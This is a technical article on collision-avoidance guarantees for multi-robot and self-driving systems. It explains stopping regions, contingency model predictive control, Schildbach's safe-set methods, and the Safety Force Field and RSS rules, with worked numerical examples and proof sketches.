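The assumption that a robot brakes exactly as planned is a strong one for real brakes. If a robot at 3 m/s brakes at 2.7 m/s² instead of 3 m/s², it needs 1.67 m to stop instead of 1.5 m. It overshoots its stopping region by 17 cm, which is enough to cause a collision if there is no margin.

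Both agents must see each other, because one alone cannot keep both safe. Suppose A sees B, but B does not see A. A uses the 0.4 m of slack it is allowed, while B cruises and uses 0.6 m. Together they use 1 m, but only 0.8 m is available. Studt and Schildbach therefore set the sensing range at 6.5 m for the vehicles with stopping discs of up to 3.25 m, since two such discs cannot overlap when the vehicles are farther apart than that.

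Compliance matters most in practice. For the roundabout policy, Pallottino and colleagues explicitly assume that all the aircraft implement the same traffic rules. The induction treats agents in pairs, so if agent C breaks the rule, A and B still cannot hit each other while both obey it. But A may swerve to avoid C and cross the line that separates it from B. A has then broken the rule too, and A and B may collide.

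### Why a fallback must not enlarge the stopping region

The premise of a valid remainder can fail even if a robot that has begun to brake keeps braking. The other agents recompute its stopping region at every step, and a badly chosen formula can make the region grow while the robot is braking.

Suppose the shared rule says that a robot always stops in exactly one second. A robot moving at 3 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² and reserves the 1.5 m it needs to stop. After 0.2 seconds, it has covered 0.54 m and slowed to 2.4 m/s. Under the rule, it now takes another full second to stop and covers 1.2 m more. It therefore stops 1.74 m from where it began, 0.24 m beyond the space it had reserved. If another robot had reserved the space just beyond that limit, the two regions now overlap, even though both robots followed the rule.

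Schildbach's formula avoids this. It finds the smallest whole number of steps in which the robot can stop and spreads the braking evenly over them. A robot at 2.9 m/s stops in five steps of 0.2 s, braking at 2.9 m/s². One step later it is moving at 2.32 m/s, and the formula gives it four steps, again at 2.9 m/s², so it will stop in the same place as before.

The stopping disc in Studt and Schildbach's work on limited sensing does not pass this test by itself. At its top speed of 3 m/s, a vehicle has a disc of radius 3.25 m. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for one step, it moves 0.56 m forward and slows to 2.6 m/s, and the radius of its disc falls to 2.90 m. The front of the new disc is 3.46 m from the vehicle's earlier position, 0.21 m beyond the front of the old one, because the formula allows for one more step of acceleration even when the vehicle is braking. The vehicles therefore cannot simply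 adopt a new disc at every step. When two new discs overlap, each vehicle cuts its own at a dividing line it has kept from earlier.

In the earlier paper on safe sets, Studt and Schildbach use a different method that also solves the problem of simultaneous moves. Each agent holds a disc and plans its next action and the fallback after it inside that disc. After the step, the agent computes the disc its new state requires. It adopts the new disc only if this overlaps no other agent's current or new disc. Otherwise it freezes, meaning it keeps the old disc.

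To prove that the discs of any two agents A and B never overlap, the paper goes through the possible cases:

- If both freeze, their discs have not changed, and they were apart before.
- If A freezes and B adopts a new disc, B has checked it against the disc that A holds. The same applies with A and B exchanged.
- If both adopt new discs, they have checked these against each other.

An agent that freezes can still carry out the rest of its fallback, because the whole fallback was planned inside the disc it keeps. An agent that adopts a new disc needs the rest of its fallback to fit inside the new one. The planner therefore also requires that, from every point along any fallback it considers, the remaining part fits inside the disc determined by the agent's state at that point.

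A drawback of the method is that agents cannot work out another agent's frozen disc from its current state alone, so they have to remember it from the previous step. Simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents had no collisions. The simulated agents satisfied all the premises, so these runs check the method and its implementation but provide little evidence about real robots.

The chip maker NVIDIA has a related rule for road traffic, in which a car may choose how hard to brake within limits. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines a minimum braking schedule, which a car in danger has to meet, and a maximum schedule, which it will never exceed. Everything the car might occupy between the two, in space and time, is its claimed set. Suppose a car moving at 20 m/s has to brake at between 4 and 8 m/s². It will stop between 25 and 50 m ahead. If it brakes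 at 6 m/s² for one second, it covers 17 m and slows to 14 m/s. It will now stop between 29.25 and 41.5 m from where it started to brake, which is within the original range.

Nistér and colleagues use this property in a proof by contradiction. Suppose that the claimed sets of two cars come to overlap. The rule requires both cars to have started braking before that. Their claimed sets did not grow from then on, so sets that were apart could not have come to overlap. Because the proof treats time as continuous, both cars react at the instant when their claimed sets are about to touch, which leaves no interval in which simultaneous moves could use up the same slack. A computer that chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds does have such intervals, so it needs a margin or a way to split the slack.

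### When the rule is stricter than necessary

The proof shows that the rule is sufficient to prevent collisions. It is also necessary if any state that violates its condition leads to a collision whatever the agents do. Nistér and colleagues point out that this holds for two cars driving towards each other on a line. Neither car has to do anything until the sum of their stopping distances equals the gap between them, at which point both have to brake to avoid a collision.

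For two equal robots at equal speed, this is exactly right. If they drive toward each other at 3 m/s each, the gap between their bodies closes at 6 m/s, and braking can reduce that rate by at most 6 m/s every second. The gap therefore shrinks by at least 3 m before they stop, which is the sum of their stopping distances.

If the speeds differ, an agent that can reverse may escape. The condition that Wang and colleagues use for a pair of robots requires the gap between their bodies to be at least

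(v_A + v_B)² / (2(a_A + a_B)),

where v_A and v_B are the speeds at which A and B approach each other and a_A and a_B are their acceleration limits. Suppose A approaches at 6 m/s, B is standing still, and both limits are 3 m/s². A needs 6 m to stop, but the formula asks for only 3 m, because B can back away while A brakes. If the gap is 4 m, the stopping regions overlap and a collision is still avoidable. But B needs free space behind it, and another robot may be standing there. The separation rule is stricter, and it never requires an agent to leave its stopping region.

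In open space, agents can also swerve. Suppose the two robots meet head-on at 6 m/s each, and can accelerate at 3 m/s² in any direction. To stop in time, they have to start braking when their centres are 14 m apart. If each swerves to its own right as hard as it can, about 10.2 m is enough. At a distance of 12 m, their stopping regions overlap, but they can still pass each other safely. At 3 m/s, combining braking and swerving works from 4.9 m, only slightly less than the 5 m needed for braking alone. The distance needed for swerving grows roughly in proportion to speed, more slowly than stopping distance, so the rule requires more unnecessary distance the faster the agents move.

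On crossing paths, the rule can be stricter than necessary even if neither robot swerves. When A was 1 m before the crossing and B was 3.2 m before it, their fallbacks conflicted at matching times. If both brake, A stops in the middle of the crossing and B runs into it. If A drives on at 3 m/s and only B brakes, their centres never come closer than about 2.1 m. The robots can therefore avoid a collision, but they would need to know which of them should go first.

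Nistér and colleagues advise against relying on evasive manoeuvres outside the agreed procedure. Such a manoeuvre is not guaranteed to be possible, and it may bring the agent into conflict with others. If A and B swerve apart in a busy hall, each may enter space that a third robot has reserved. The agents could instead agree in advance to swerve right. Swerving would then be the fallback, and each agent would have to reserve the space to its right beforehand.

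## Planning from observed positions and speeds alone

The separation rule determines which actions an agent may take. Several times a second, a planner has to choose one that brings the agent closer to its goal and still leaves it with an acceptable fallback. Schildbach's Contingency Model-based Control, from December 2025, does this using only the positions and velocities that each agent can observe. Studt and Schildbach extended it twice in 2026.

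All three methods use model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. The controller has a model of how the vehicle responds to inputs such as steering and braking. At each step, it uses the model to compare sequences of inputs over the next few seconds. Among those that satisfy constraints such as a speed limit, it picks the one that minimizes an objective, which might combine the distance left to the goal with a penalty for harsh acceleration. The vehicle carries out only the first input in that sequence. A fraction of a second later, the controller measures the new state and plans again.

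### Two plans that share their first action

An ordinary controller of this kind computes one plan, which prepares the vehicle only for what the model predicts. The controller in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019) computes two plans at once. The intended plan follows the desired path, and the fallback handles a particular emergency, such as ice on the road. The plans may differ after the first input, which is the only one the car applies before it plans again.

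The intended plan and the fallback begin with the same action, so the car can still follow the fallback after taking the first step of its intended plan. It takes that step without having to choose between the plans, then computes two new ones.

Alsterda and colleagues tested this with a Volkswagen GTI that took a left-hand bend at 5 m/s. The intended plan assumed snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the fallback assumed ice, with a coefficient of 0.10. When the bend was polished ice, the car with a single-plan controller followed the middle of the lane, lost its grip and slid off the road. With the two-plan controller, the car entered wide and steered early, which made the turn gentler, and it drifted only 20 cm over the edge. The car could cross the edge because the controller treated staying inside it as a soft constraint, which a plan may violate for a penalty. The second plan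 raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds.

Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) write in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* that the risk of such an emergency depends on the situation, and that a car can recognise it from context or through its sensors. An agent surrounded by others faces an emergency when they leave it no room to continue, and its fallback is to stop.

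In Schildbach's method and its extensions, only the fallback has to satisfy the collision constraints. The intended plan may pass through another robot's current position. This is harmless because the robot carries out only the plan's first action, which is also part of a collision-free fallback. Constraining only the fallback also means that the robot doesn't need to know where the others are going.

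### Braking trajectories and the planes between them

Schildbach designed Contingency Model-based Control for robots that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit a. All the robots have the same radius ρ and choose a new acceleration at the same moments, T seconds apart. At each step, every robot follows the same procedure.

It begins by working out how every robot, including itself, would brake. A robot moving at speed v needs

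Ñ = ⌈v/(aT)⌉

steps to stop, where the brackets mean rounding up. The shared rule assumes that it keeps its direction and brakes evenly over those steps, at v/(ÑT). Everything in the formula is either observable or known in advance, so all the robots calculate the same braking trajectories.

For example, two robots each have a radius of 1 m, an acceleration limit of 3 m/s² and a time step of 0.2 seconds. Robot A heads east at 2 m/s and is 4 m from the point where their paths cross. Robot B heads north at 2 m/s and is 2 m from that point. Each can stop in four steps by braking at 2.5 m/s², travelling another 0.8 m as it does.

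Next, each robot divides the space between itself and every other robot. For each future step, it takes the two positions predicted by the braking trajectories and connects them with a straight line. It then draws the plane that cuts this line in half at a right angle. To leave room for its body, the robot must keep its centre at least ρ from the plane on its own side. For A, this gives the constraint

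g · p ≤ g · p_A + d/2 − ρ,

where p is the position A plans for that step, p_A is the position predicted for it, d is the distance between the two predicted positions, and g is the direction from A's to B's.

After the first step, the predicted positions of A and B are 4.0 m apart, so A may end up as much as 1.0 m closer to B than predicted. Once both have stopped, they are 3.4 m apart in the prediction, and A's allowance shrinks to 0.7 m. B has the same allowance toward A. The constraint limits A only in the direction of B, so A can still move sideways along the plane.

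There is one such constraint for each neighbour at each future step. A robot with four neighbours that looks five steps ahead has 20, all linear.

### Choosing an acceleration

The robot now chooses its accelerations for the next N steps. The first acceleration determines its position and velocity after one step, and therefore the braking trajectory the others will predict for it. That trajectory must satisfy all the plane constraints. The remaining accelerations affect only the intended plan, which must stay within the acceleration limit and keep the robot inside its permitted area.

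There is a complication, because the number of steps needed to stop depends on the new speed, which the robot has not chosen yet. Rounding up also makes this number jump, which would make the optimisation hard to solve. Schildbach avoids the problem by fixing the number in advance and checking it afterwards. In one step, a robot can change its speed by at most aT, so the number can rise by one, stay the same or fall by one. The robot tries these three possibilities in order:

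1. It assumes one more stopping step than before and solves the optimisation. If the new speed really does require that many steps, it accepts the solution.
2. Otherwise, it assumes the same number as before, caps its speed to match, and checks again.
3. If that fails too, it assumes one step fewer, caps its speed accordingly, and applies the result.

Suppose A keeps to its straight path and wants to go as fast as possible. It first assumes that it will need five steps to stop, and the planes then limit it to accelerating to about 2.26 m/s. But a robot at 2.26 m/s stops in four steps, so the others would predict a different fallback from the one A has checked. A rejects the solution and assumes four steps, which caps its speed at 2.4 m/s. This time, A can stay within the planes while accelerating at 2 m/s² to exactly 2.4 m/s. The shared rule gives four steps for that speed, so A accepts the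 solution.

B can accelerate at the full 3 m/s² because it is moving mostly across the line between the two robots rather than along it. If both then braked, they would stop with their centres 2.6 m apart, even though neither knew the other would speed up.

With the number of stopping steps fixed, the problem is convex if the cost function and the permitted area are convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so solvers can find it quickly and reliably. The robot solves at most three such problems per step.

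### Why the planes can change at every step

The robots draw new planes after each step, and Schildbach proves by induction that a fallback on the correct side of the old planes is also on the correct side of the new ones. Both robots kept at least ρ from the old plane, so their new fallbacks are at least 2ρ apart at every future step. Each new plane lies halfway between the new fallbacks, which leaves each robot at least ρ on its side. In the example, the stopping points of A and B are now 2.6 m apart, so each robot has 0.3 m to spare.

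If a moving robot continues its fallback, it needs one fewer step to stop, so the third possibility in the list always has a solution. A robot that has already stopped can use the second possibility and stay where it is. A robot therefore never runs out of acceptable actions.

A robot can also ignore others that are far enough away. Schildbach suggests a threshold of roughly twice the braking distance from top speed, which is 3 m for robots with a top speed of 3 m/s and an acceleration limit of 3 m/s². That is too short if measured between centres. Two such robots approaching head-on at top speed need 5 m between their centres to stop in time. They can come 1.2 m closer before they next check, so they would have to take each other into account at 6.2 m.

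### Two simulations with five robots

Schildbach tested the method in two simulations, each with five robots on a flat surface. Each robot had a radius of 1 m, a top speed of 3 m/s and an acceleration limit of 3 m/s². The robots chose a new acceleration every 0.2 seconds and planned 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, ahead. The objective function penalised acceleration, as well as distance from the target and speed at the end of the plan.

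In the first simulation, the robots started at random positions in a 20 m by 20 m square and drove to random targets. They received four sets of targets, one every 20 seconds, over an 80-second run. The simulator would have let robots pass through each other, so only the control method kept them apart. No two robots' centres came closer than 2 m, the distance at which their bodies would touch. One robot could not quite reach its last target because another had already stopped at a target less than 2 m away.

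The second simulation lasted 30 seconds and used a 60 m by 20 m area with a bottleneck in the middle. The robots started at random positions on the left, and their targets on the right were in reverse order, so they had to change order as they passed through the bottleneck. Again, all distances stayed above 2 m. An area with a bottleneck is not convex, so Schildbach's result that the optimisation is convex does not cover this case. Robots occasionally blocked each other in both scenarios. Symmetry makes such blocking more likely, which is partly why he randomised the starting positions in the second.

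Five robots of this size cover only about 4% of the square, so the first simulation was not crowded. Schildbach calls the examples small, but they are a useful check that the planner makes progress, which the proof does not guarantee.

### From one braking trajectory to a safe set

Unlike Schildbach's robots, a car can't accelerate sideways as easily as forwards. Its path depends on its speed and steering angle, and its dynamics are nonlinear, so the effects of two inputs don't simply add up. A car in a bend may have to steer while it brakes, so other cars can't assume that it will stop in a straight line.

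In May 2026, Studt and Schildbach solved this by giving each agent a region, which they call a safe set, instead of a single braking trajectory. The safe set has to contain at least one way for the agent to stop or reach another state it can hold, but the other agents don't need to know which one it would use. The agent can steer freely and change its plan at every step, as long as its fallback stays inside the region. In the simulations, the safe sets are the stopping discs described earlier.

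This flexibility makes the computation harder. The optimisation is generally no longer convex, even for robots with simple dynamics, and a solver may fail to find a solution that exists. But the recursive feasibility proof shows that continuing the previous fallback is always a solution, so an agent that has stored this fallback can use it if the solver fails.

Both 2026 papers require that, at every point along a fallback, the rest of it fits inside the agent's disc at that moment, a condition they call tail containment. For example, a vehicle with a radius of 0.4 m that can accelerate at 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s² has a disc with a radius of 0.59 m once it has slowed to 0.4 m/s, so it must stop within another 0.19 m. A fallback that kept it moving at 0.4 m/s for three more steps of 0.2 seconds would carry it 0.24 m, past the edge of the disc. Tail containment rules out such a fallback from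 the start, so the vehicle never depends on space that the others will soon treat as given up.

An agent could satisfy all of these constraints by never moving. Studt and Schildbach therefore add a constraint that stops the agent's fallback from getting worse. They give each fallback a cost, which combines the distance between its end state and the agent's destination with the effort of reaching that end state. At each step, the cost must not be higher than it would be if the agent continued its previous fallback. They prove that this cost never rises and that the agent gets ever closer to the end state of its current fallback. This end state may not be the destination, because the agent may come to rest in front of something that permanently blocks its way.

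The simulated agents in the May paper were again robots that could accelerate in any direction. They had a radius of 0.2 m, a top speed of 3 m/s and an acceleration limit of 3.5 m/s², and they planned 20 steps ahead, each 0.1 seconds long. Besides the runs with up to 20 agents, Studt and Schildbach sent a group through a narrow passage between two obstacles. All the agents got through without a collision. Some occasionally had to freeze, keeping their old discs, but never for long. The theory covers nonlinear dynamics, but these simulations did not test that case.

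### What the August paper removed

Under the May method, agents must remember each other's frozen discs from the previous step. Each agent therefore has to track all the others continuously, which is impossible if its sensors have limited range.

A newcomer has no such memory. If it sees that the discs of two agents, calculated from their current states, would overlap, it knows that they must have frozen, but not where their real discs are. It then has to assume the worst. An agent of radius r is always somewhere inside its own disc, whose radius is at most R_max. The centre of the disc can therefore be up to R_max − r away from the agent, and the disc reaches another R_max beyond that. The newcomer has to stay out of a circle around the agent with a radius of

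2R_max − r.

For vehicles with a radius of 0.4 m and discs with a radius of up to 3.25 m, the circle has a radius of 6.1 m and covers 3.5 times the area of the largest disc.

In August 2026, Studt and Schildbach removed the need to remember other agents' discs, and with it the assumption that every agent can see all the others. An agent's generated safe set is the disc that anyone can calculate from its current state. Its active safe set is the part of that disc it may use. Other agents can always treat the whole disc as occupied, so they don't need to know which part the agent is using.

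While the generated discs of two agents are apart, each agent draws a line halfway between them, perpendicular to the line connecting their centres. Both have the same information, so they draw the same line, which the paper calls a separator. They redraw it at every step until the discs overlap. Then both keep the last separator, and each cuts off the part of its own disc that lies beyond it. When the discs are apart again, the agents start redrawing the separator.

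The cut never makes an agent's fallback invalid. One step before the discs first overlapped, each agent's whole disc was on its own side of the line, and so was the fallback inside it. Tail containment ensures that the rest of this fallback fits inside the new disc, so it fits inside the part that remains after the cut.

An agent still needs some memory to store a line for each neighbour whose disc overlaps its own, but it can draw that line from what it sees at a single moment.

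### Vehicles that have only just sensed each other

To draw a line, two vehicles must sense each other while their discs are still apart. They may never do so if they approach each other quickly. The sensing range in the August simulation is 6.5 m, exactly twice the largest disc radius. Suppose two vehicles are 7 m apart, just out of sensing range, and driving towards each other at 3 m/s each. After one 0.2-second step, they are 5.8 m apart and sense each other for the first time, but their discs already overlap and they have no earlier line to use.

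Studt and Schildbach add a start-up rule for this case, called bootstrapping. Each vehicle stays within the disc it had one step earlier until the discs are apart and it can draw a line. The two earlier discs cannot have overlapped, because the vehicles were still outside each other's sensing range. Each vehicle uses only its own earlier disc, so it doesn't need to know where the other was.

The start-up rule can force a vehicle to brake hard. Each vehicle in the example has moved forward 0.6 m, which leaves 2.65 m between its centre and the front of its earlier disc. It needs 2.25 m to stop and another 0.4 m for its own body, so it has to brake almost as hard as it can. If the two had sensed each other at 7 m, they would have drawn a line 3.5 m from each. After moving forward 0.6 m, each would have 2.9 m left and would only need to slow to about 2.8 m/s over the next step.

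A sensing range of 6.5 m is enough for safety, but a somewhat longer range would make the drive smoother. Two of these vehicles can come at most 1.2 m closer in one step, so with a range of 7.7 m they would always sense each other at least once before their discs overlapped and would never need the start-up rule.

### Fifty vehicles at an intersection

Studt and Schildbach tested the August method on a simulated 20 m by 20 m four-way intersection. This time the vehicles moved like cars. They had a wheelbase of 1 m, could turn their front wheels by up to 28 degrees, and could not reverse. Their size and limits on speed, acceleration and braking were the same as for the stopping discs earlier.

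A new vehicle arrived every 2 seconds if there was enough room for it to enter. On average, half of the vehicles were to go straight, a quarter to turn left and a quarter to turn right. No vehicle had access to the others' routes or plans. Each vehicle planned its intended trajectory ten steps, or 2 seconds, ahead. Its fallback trajectory had to stay within its lane, but its intended trajectory could leave the lane subject to a penalty.

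All 50 vehicles crossed the intersection and left by the correct exit. No two vehicles' centres came closer than 1.026 m. Their bodies would touch at 0.8 m, so the gap between them was always at least 22.6 cm.

This distance gives little idea of how closely the vehicles can pass at speed. A stationary vehicle's disc has a radius of 0.43 m, so two vehicles waiting side by side could be 1 m apart even if neither cut its disc. The fact that all 50 vehicles got across is more informative, because at top speed two uncut discs need 6.5 m between their centres, almost a third of the width of the area.

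The three methods rest on the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Contingency Model-based Control (December 2025) | Safe sets with memory (May 2026) | Safe sets with limited sensing (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Can accelerate equally in all directions | Known, may be nonlinear, and the same everywhere in space | As in May |
| Shared knowledge | Size and limits, identical for all agents | Rules for generating and updating every agent's safe set | Rule for generating every agent's safe set |
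| Sensing | Exact states of all agents | Exact states of all agents | Exact states of all agents within twice the largest disc radius |
| Memory | None needed for others | Others' safe sets from the previous step | Own lines and earlier discs |
| Timing | Synchronised clocks | Common time steps | Common time steps |
| Execution | Exactly as planned | Exactly as planned | Exactly as planned |
| Start | Every agent has an acceptable plan | As in December, and no safe sets overlap | As in May |

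All three also require every agent to follow the rules. None of them allows for measurement noise.

### Joining and leaving a group

The method would not work at the intersection if it required a fixed group of vehicles. Engineers call a system "plug and play" if agents can join or leave while it is running. Schildbach's first method already allows this, because a robot's braking trajectory depends only on its current state. A new robot may join if the robots already there still have acceptable plans after accounting for the newcomer.

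In the 2026 methods, a new agent may join if it has an acceptable plan and its safe set doesn't overlap any other agent's. Otherwise it has to wait. The other agents don't have to approve its arrival or change how they plan.

Under the August method, a vehicle waiting at rest can join 3.7 m from one passing at top speed, because their discs have radii of 0.43 m and 3.25 m. Under the May method, the same vehicle would have to stay 6.5 m away if the passing one had frozen its disc. Studt and Schildbach also simulated the May method with three agents joining a running group and another leaving later, and there were no collisions.

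Leaving a group is easier than joining one. When an agent leaves, the others have one fewer constraint, which cannot make an acceptable plan unacceptable. But the agent has to physically leave the area, because a car that switches off its planner in the middle of an intersection is still an obstacle.

Agents that exchange messages can also join a group safely. In *Model Predictive Control for Multi-Agent Systems under Limited Communication* (Saccani, Fagiano and colleagues, 2023), each agent plans a safe trajectory alongside its intended one, with the same first action, to prepare for newcomers and for changes in who can communicate with whom. In *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026), agents can join without waiting for approval from the others and are still guaranteed to avoid collisions.

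*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) guarantees that agents stay safe for all time, even if they join and plan at different moments. Each agent must keep its trajectory within a radius that depends on its radio range. This is similar to the August paper's condition on sensing range, because in both cases an agent must be able to detect another before their plans can conflict.

### Comparable planners and tests on real robots

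All the evidence for Schildbach's method and its two extensions comes from simulations that satisfy the assumptions. The August paper leaves hardware experiments and robustness to disturbances and model errors to future work. Other planners that don't share their plans have already run on real robots, but without a guarantee that an acceptable plan will always exist.

Several of these planners divide space according to the robots' current positions. A robot's Voronoi cell is the area closer to it than to any other robot. If every robot stays inside its own cell, with a margin for its body, no two can collide. Arul and Manocha use this argument to prove that the agents in their method don't collide.

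But a fast robot may be unable to stop before the edge of its cell. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) therefore shrinks the cell further by the robot's stopping distance, v²/(2a). The paper describes this buffer as heuristic, so it is not part of a proof.

Schildbach places his planes between the robots' future positions instead, which lets them drive closer together. Suppose two robots with a radius of 1 m drive one behind the other at 3 m/s, with their centres 3.5 m apart, and can brake at 3 m/s². A boundary halfway between their present positions is 1.75 m ahead of the rear robot's centre. After subtracting its radius, the rear robot has 0.75 m in which to stop. It needs 1.5 m, so it would have to slow to 2.1 m/s. Schildbach's rule puts the plane between the points where the robots would stop, which moves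 it 1.5 m forward. The rear robot may then stop up to 0.75 m beyond its predicted stopping point. Driving on for another step uses only 0.6 m of this, so it can keep its speed.

*RLSS* (Şenbaşlar, Hönig and Ayanian, 2023) presents a planner that needs even less information, because each robot observes only the others' positions, not their velocities. Both robots in a pair compute the same plane between them, and each stays on its own side until it next plans. The method guarantees safety whenever the optimisation has a solution. In one set of simulated mazes, the planner failed to find a solution about once in 10,000 attempts, and the robot then continued with its old plan. No robots collided in those runs.

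Şenbaşlar and colleagues also compared RLSS with a planner by Park and Kim, which uses the other robots' velocities as well as their positions to predict their trajectories. In the hardest maze, 22 of the 32 robots using Park and Kim's planner collided, while none using RLSS did. Knowing the others' velocities is therefore not enough to make a planner safe. Contingency Model-based Control uses velocities to calculate what each robot has agreed to do in an emergency, which is more dependable than a prediction of where it will go.

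The same researchers ran their planner on wheeled robots and on six small quadcopters. A motion-capture system measured the robots' positions, since the robots did not sense each other, and a single base computer ran a separate planning process for each one. The experiments show that the planner can control real machines in real time, but not that it would work with the machines' own sensors and computers.

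*RVC-NMPC* (Krátký, Pěnička and colleagues, 2025) reports the fastest flights. Its planner combines model predictive control with the velocity constraints of ORCA, and needs only the current positions and velocities of the other drones. It computes one constraint for each neighbour and applies it until the two drones would have passed each other. In nine flights, three drones swapped places across a circle with a radius of 10 m. They reached about 18 m/s and never came closer than 1.79 m. The drones shared their positions and velocities by Wi-Fi, although Krátký and colleagues note that onboard sensors could provide the same information.

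In simulation, ten drones shared a space 20 m by 20 m and 1 m high. Over three hours, they flew to more than 50,000 random destinations at up to 25.9 m/s without a collision. The planner has no theoretical guarantee because it treats the velocity constraints as soft. If it cannot satisfy all of them, it violates some as little as possible, and the drone keeps flying.

A few times in the simulation, the drones came much closer together than usual. The most critical cases occurred when a drone was already accelerating as hard as it could to avoid one neighbour and then had to avoid another. A robot using Schildbach's method would not get into this situation as long as the method's assumptions held, because it would have kept enough room to stop for both neighbours at once.

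## Road traffic: the Safety Force Field and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Every robot in the simulations of Schildbach's method follows the same rule, but on a public road most of the other agents are human drivers, who may brake late, drift out of their lane or run a red light. Suppose a car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the car in front brakes and the car behind speeds up, the one in the middle has nowhere to go.

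Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to show that no car can guarantee its safety regardless of what other cars do. A car could avoid such positions only by never leaving the car park. Nistér and colleagues consider requiring only passive safety, but reject the idea because a car held to it could never drive at speed on a congested motorway, where other cars can close in from all sides.

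Two companies have instead defined the duties that road users have to each other. NVIDIA's model is the Safety Force Field. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, calls its model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Both companies chose the duties so that no collision can happen if everyone fulfils them. Any collision therefore means that someone failed in a duty, and the aim is that the self-driving car should never do so.

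Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want such rules because test drives cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the paper's target for self-driving cars is once in a billion. A billion-hour test at 30 mph would cover 30 billion miles, and a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would still have a 37% chance of completing it without one. Any change to the planning software would require a new test.

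### The Safety Force Field

In NVIDIA's model, each road user has a fallback trajectory, called its safety procedure, and has to begin it before it is too late. Nister, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application, give equations for a simple version. A car's state consists of its position y, its direction d and its speed v, which change according to

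ẏ = v d, ḋ = v κ d⊥, v̇ = a,

where κ is the curvature of its path, a is its acceleration and d⊥ is the direction at right angles to d. In the safety procedure, the car sets κ to zero, so that it goes straight, and brakes until it stops. It must brake at least as hard as a lower limit b and no harder than an upper limit B.

The procedure can also include steering. A car in a car park might continue on its current steering circle, while a car changing lanes on a motorway would line up with the road as it brakes. A pedestrian's procedure can be to run in any direction as fast as possible, in which case the car keeps clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach.

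The two braking limits protect different neighbours. In the patent application's example, a car at 60 mph may take between three and four seconds to stop, so it will come to rest between 40 and 54 m ahead. An oncoming driver has to allow for the 54 m, and a driver behind for the 40 m. The car's claimed set covers everything between these extremes.

Nistér and colleagues measure the danger between two cars with a safety potential, which is zero when the cars' claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. One way to calculate it is to imagine that both cars carry out their safety procedures and can pass through each other, then add up how long each keeps moving after they first touch.

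For example, suppose two cars approach each other, each at 20 m/s, and both brake at 4 m/s², so each needs five seconds to stop. If they start 84 m apart, they collide after three seconds at 8 m/s each. Each car still has two seconds of braking left, so the potential is 4. If they start 64 m apart, the potential is 6 and they collide at 12 m/s each. In this case, the potential is proportional to the speed of impact.

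Under the main rule, each driver's action must do at least as much to reduce the potential as the safety procedure would. A driver may therefore swerve or accelerate instead of braking if that helps at least as much. The safety procedure itself is always allowed, even if no other action is.

### Why the safety potential cannot rise

The potential ρ depends on the states of both cars, x_A and x_B. The proof needs two properties of ρ, which appear in Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, an entry in an online catalogue of ways to measure danger in traffic:

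- ρ is positive whenever the claimed sets overlap.
- ρ does not rise if both cars carry out their safety procedures.

The second property holds because, as in NVIDIA's proof by contradiction, a car's claimed set does not grow while it brakes within its limits.

By the chain rule, the rate at which ρ changes is the sum of one term for each car:

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x_A) · ẋ_A + (∂ρ/∂x_B) · ẋ_B.

The first term depends on what A does now, and the second on what B does now. Let s_A be the rate at which A's state would change under its safety procedure, and s_B the same for B. The rule requires A to choose an action for which

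(∂ρ/∂x_A) · ẋ_A ≤ (∂ρ/∂x_A) · s_A,

and B has to satisfy the same inequality with its own state. Adding the two gives

dρ/dt ≤ (∂ρ/∂x_A) · s_A + (∂ρ/∂x_B) · s_B.

The right-hand side is the rate at which ρ would change if both cars carried out their safety procedures. The second property makes this rate at most zero, so ρ never rises. If the claimed sets are apart at the start, ρ starts at zero and stays there, because it never rises and is never negative. The first property then ensures that the claimed sets never overlap. Each car's body is always part of its own claimed set, so the cars never touch.

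With more than two cars, the argument applies to each pair. A car may have a separate constraint for each neighbour, but its safety procedure satisfies all of them at once.

The chain rule only works if ρ is smooth. Nistér and colleagues suggest a potential that starts to rise smoothly just before the claimed sets overlap, which also gives a car some warning. The two cars must also use the same potential. If A's calculation assumes that B will brake at 4 m/s² or more, but B's own limit is 3 m/s², the calculation leaves out part of the space B may need, and the proof no longer applies.

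### Oncoming, following and cutting in

Two oncoming cars both have to brake once the gap between them equals the sum of their stopping distances. If each is travelling at 20 m/s and b is 4 m/s², that gap is 100 m. The main rule forbids braking more weakly than b because doing so would push a car's claimed set further into the other's.

The rule is the same when one car follows another, but it produces a duty for only one of them. Let the follower's front bumper be at position p_F and its speed be v_F. If it brakes as weakly as it may, it stops at

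p_F + v_F²/(2b).

This is the front edge of its claimed set once it has stopped. The leader's rear bumper is at p_L and its speed is v_L. If it brakes as hard as it may, its rear bumper stops at

p_L + v_L²/(2B),

which is the rear edge of its claimed set. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The follower needs up to 50 m to stop and the leader may need only 25 m, so the edges meet when the gap between the cars is 25 m. How fast the edges move depends on how hard each car is braking:

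| Braking | Front edge of the follower's claimed set | Rear edge of the leader's claimed set |
|---|---|---|
| None | moves forwards at 20 m/s | moves forwards at 20 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | stands still | moves forwards at 10 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | moves backwards at 20 m/s | stands still |

The follower must not move its edge forwards, so it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The leader must not let its edge move backwards, so it may cruise, accelerate or brake to a halt at up to 8 m/s². Only the follower therefore has to act, although the rule doesn't mention leaders or followers.

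If both cars cruise, the edges move forwards together and the overlap does not grow. The follower still has to brake, because the rule depends only on the follower's own contribution to the overlap. Otherwise the follower would be relying on the leader to keep going.

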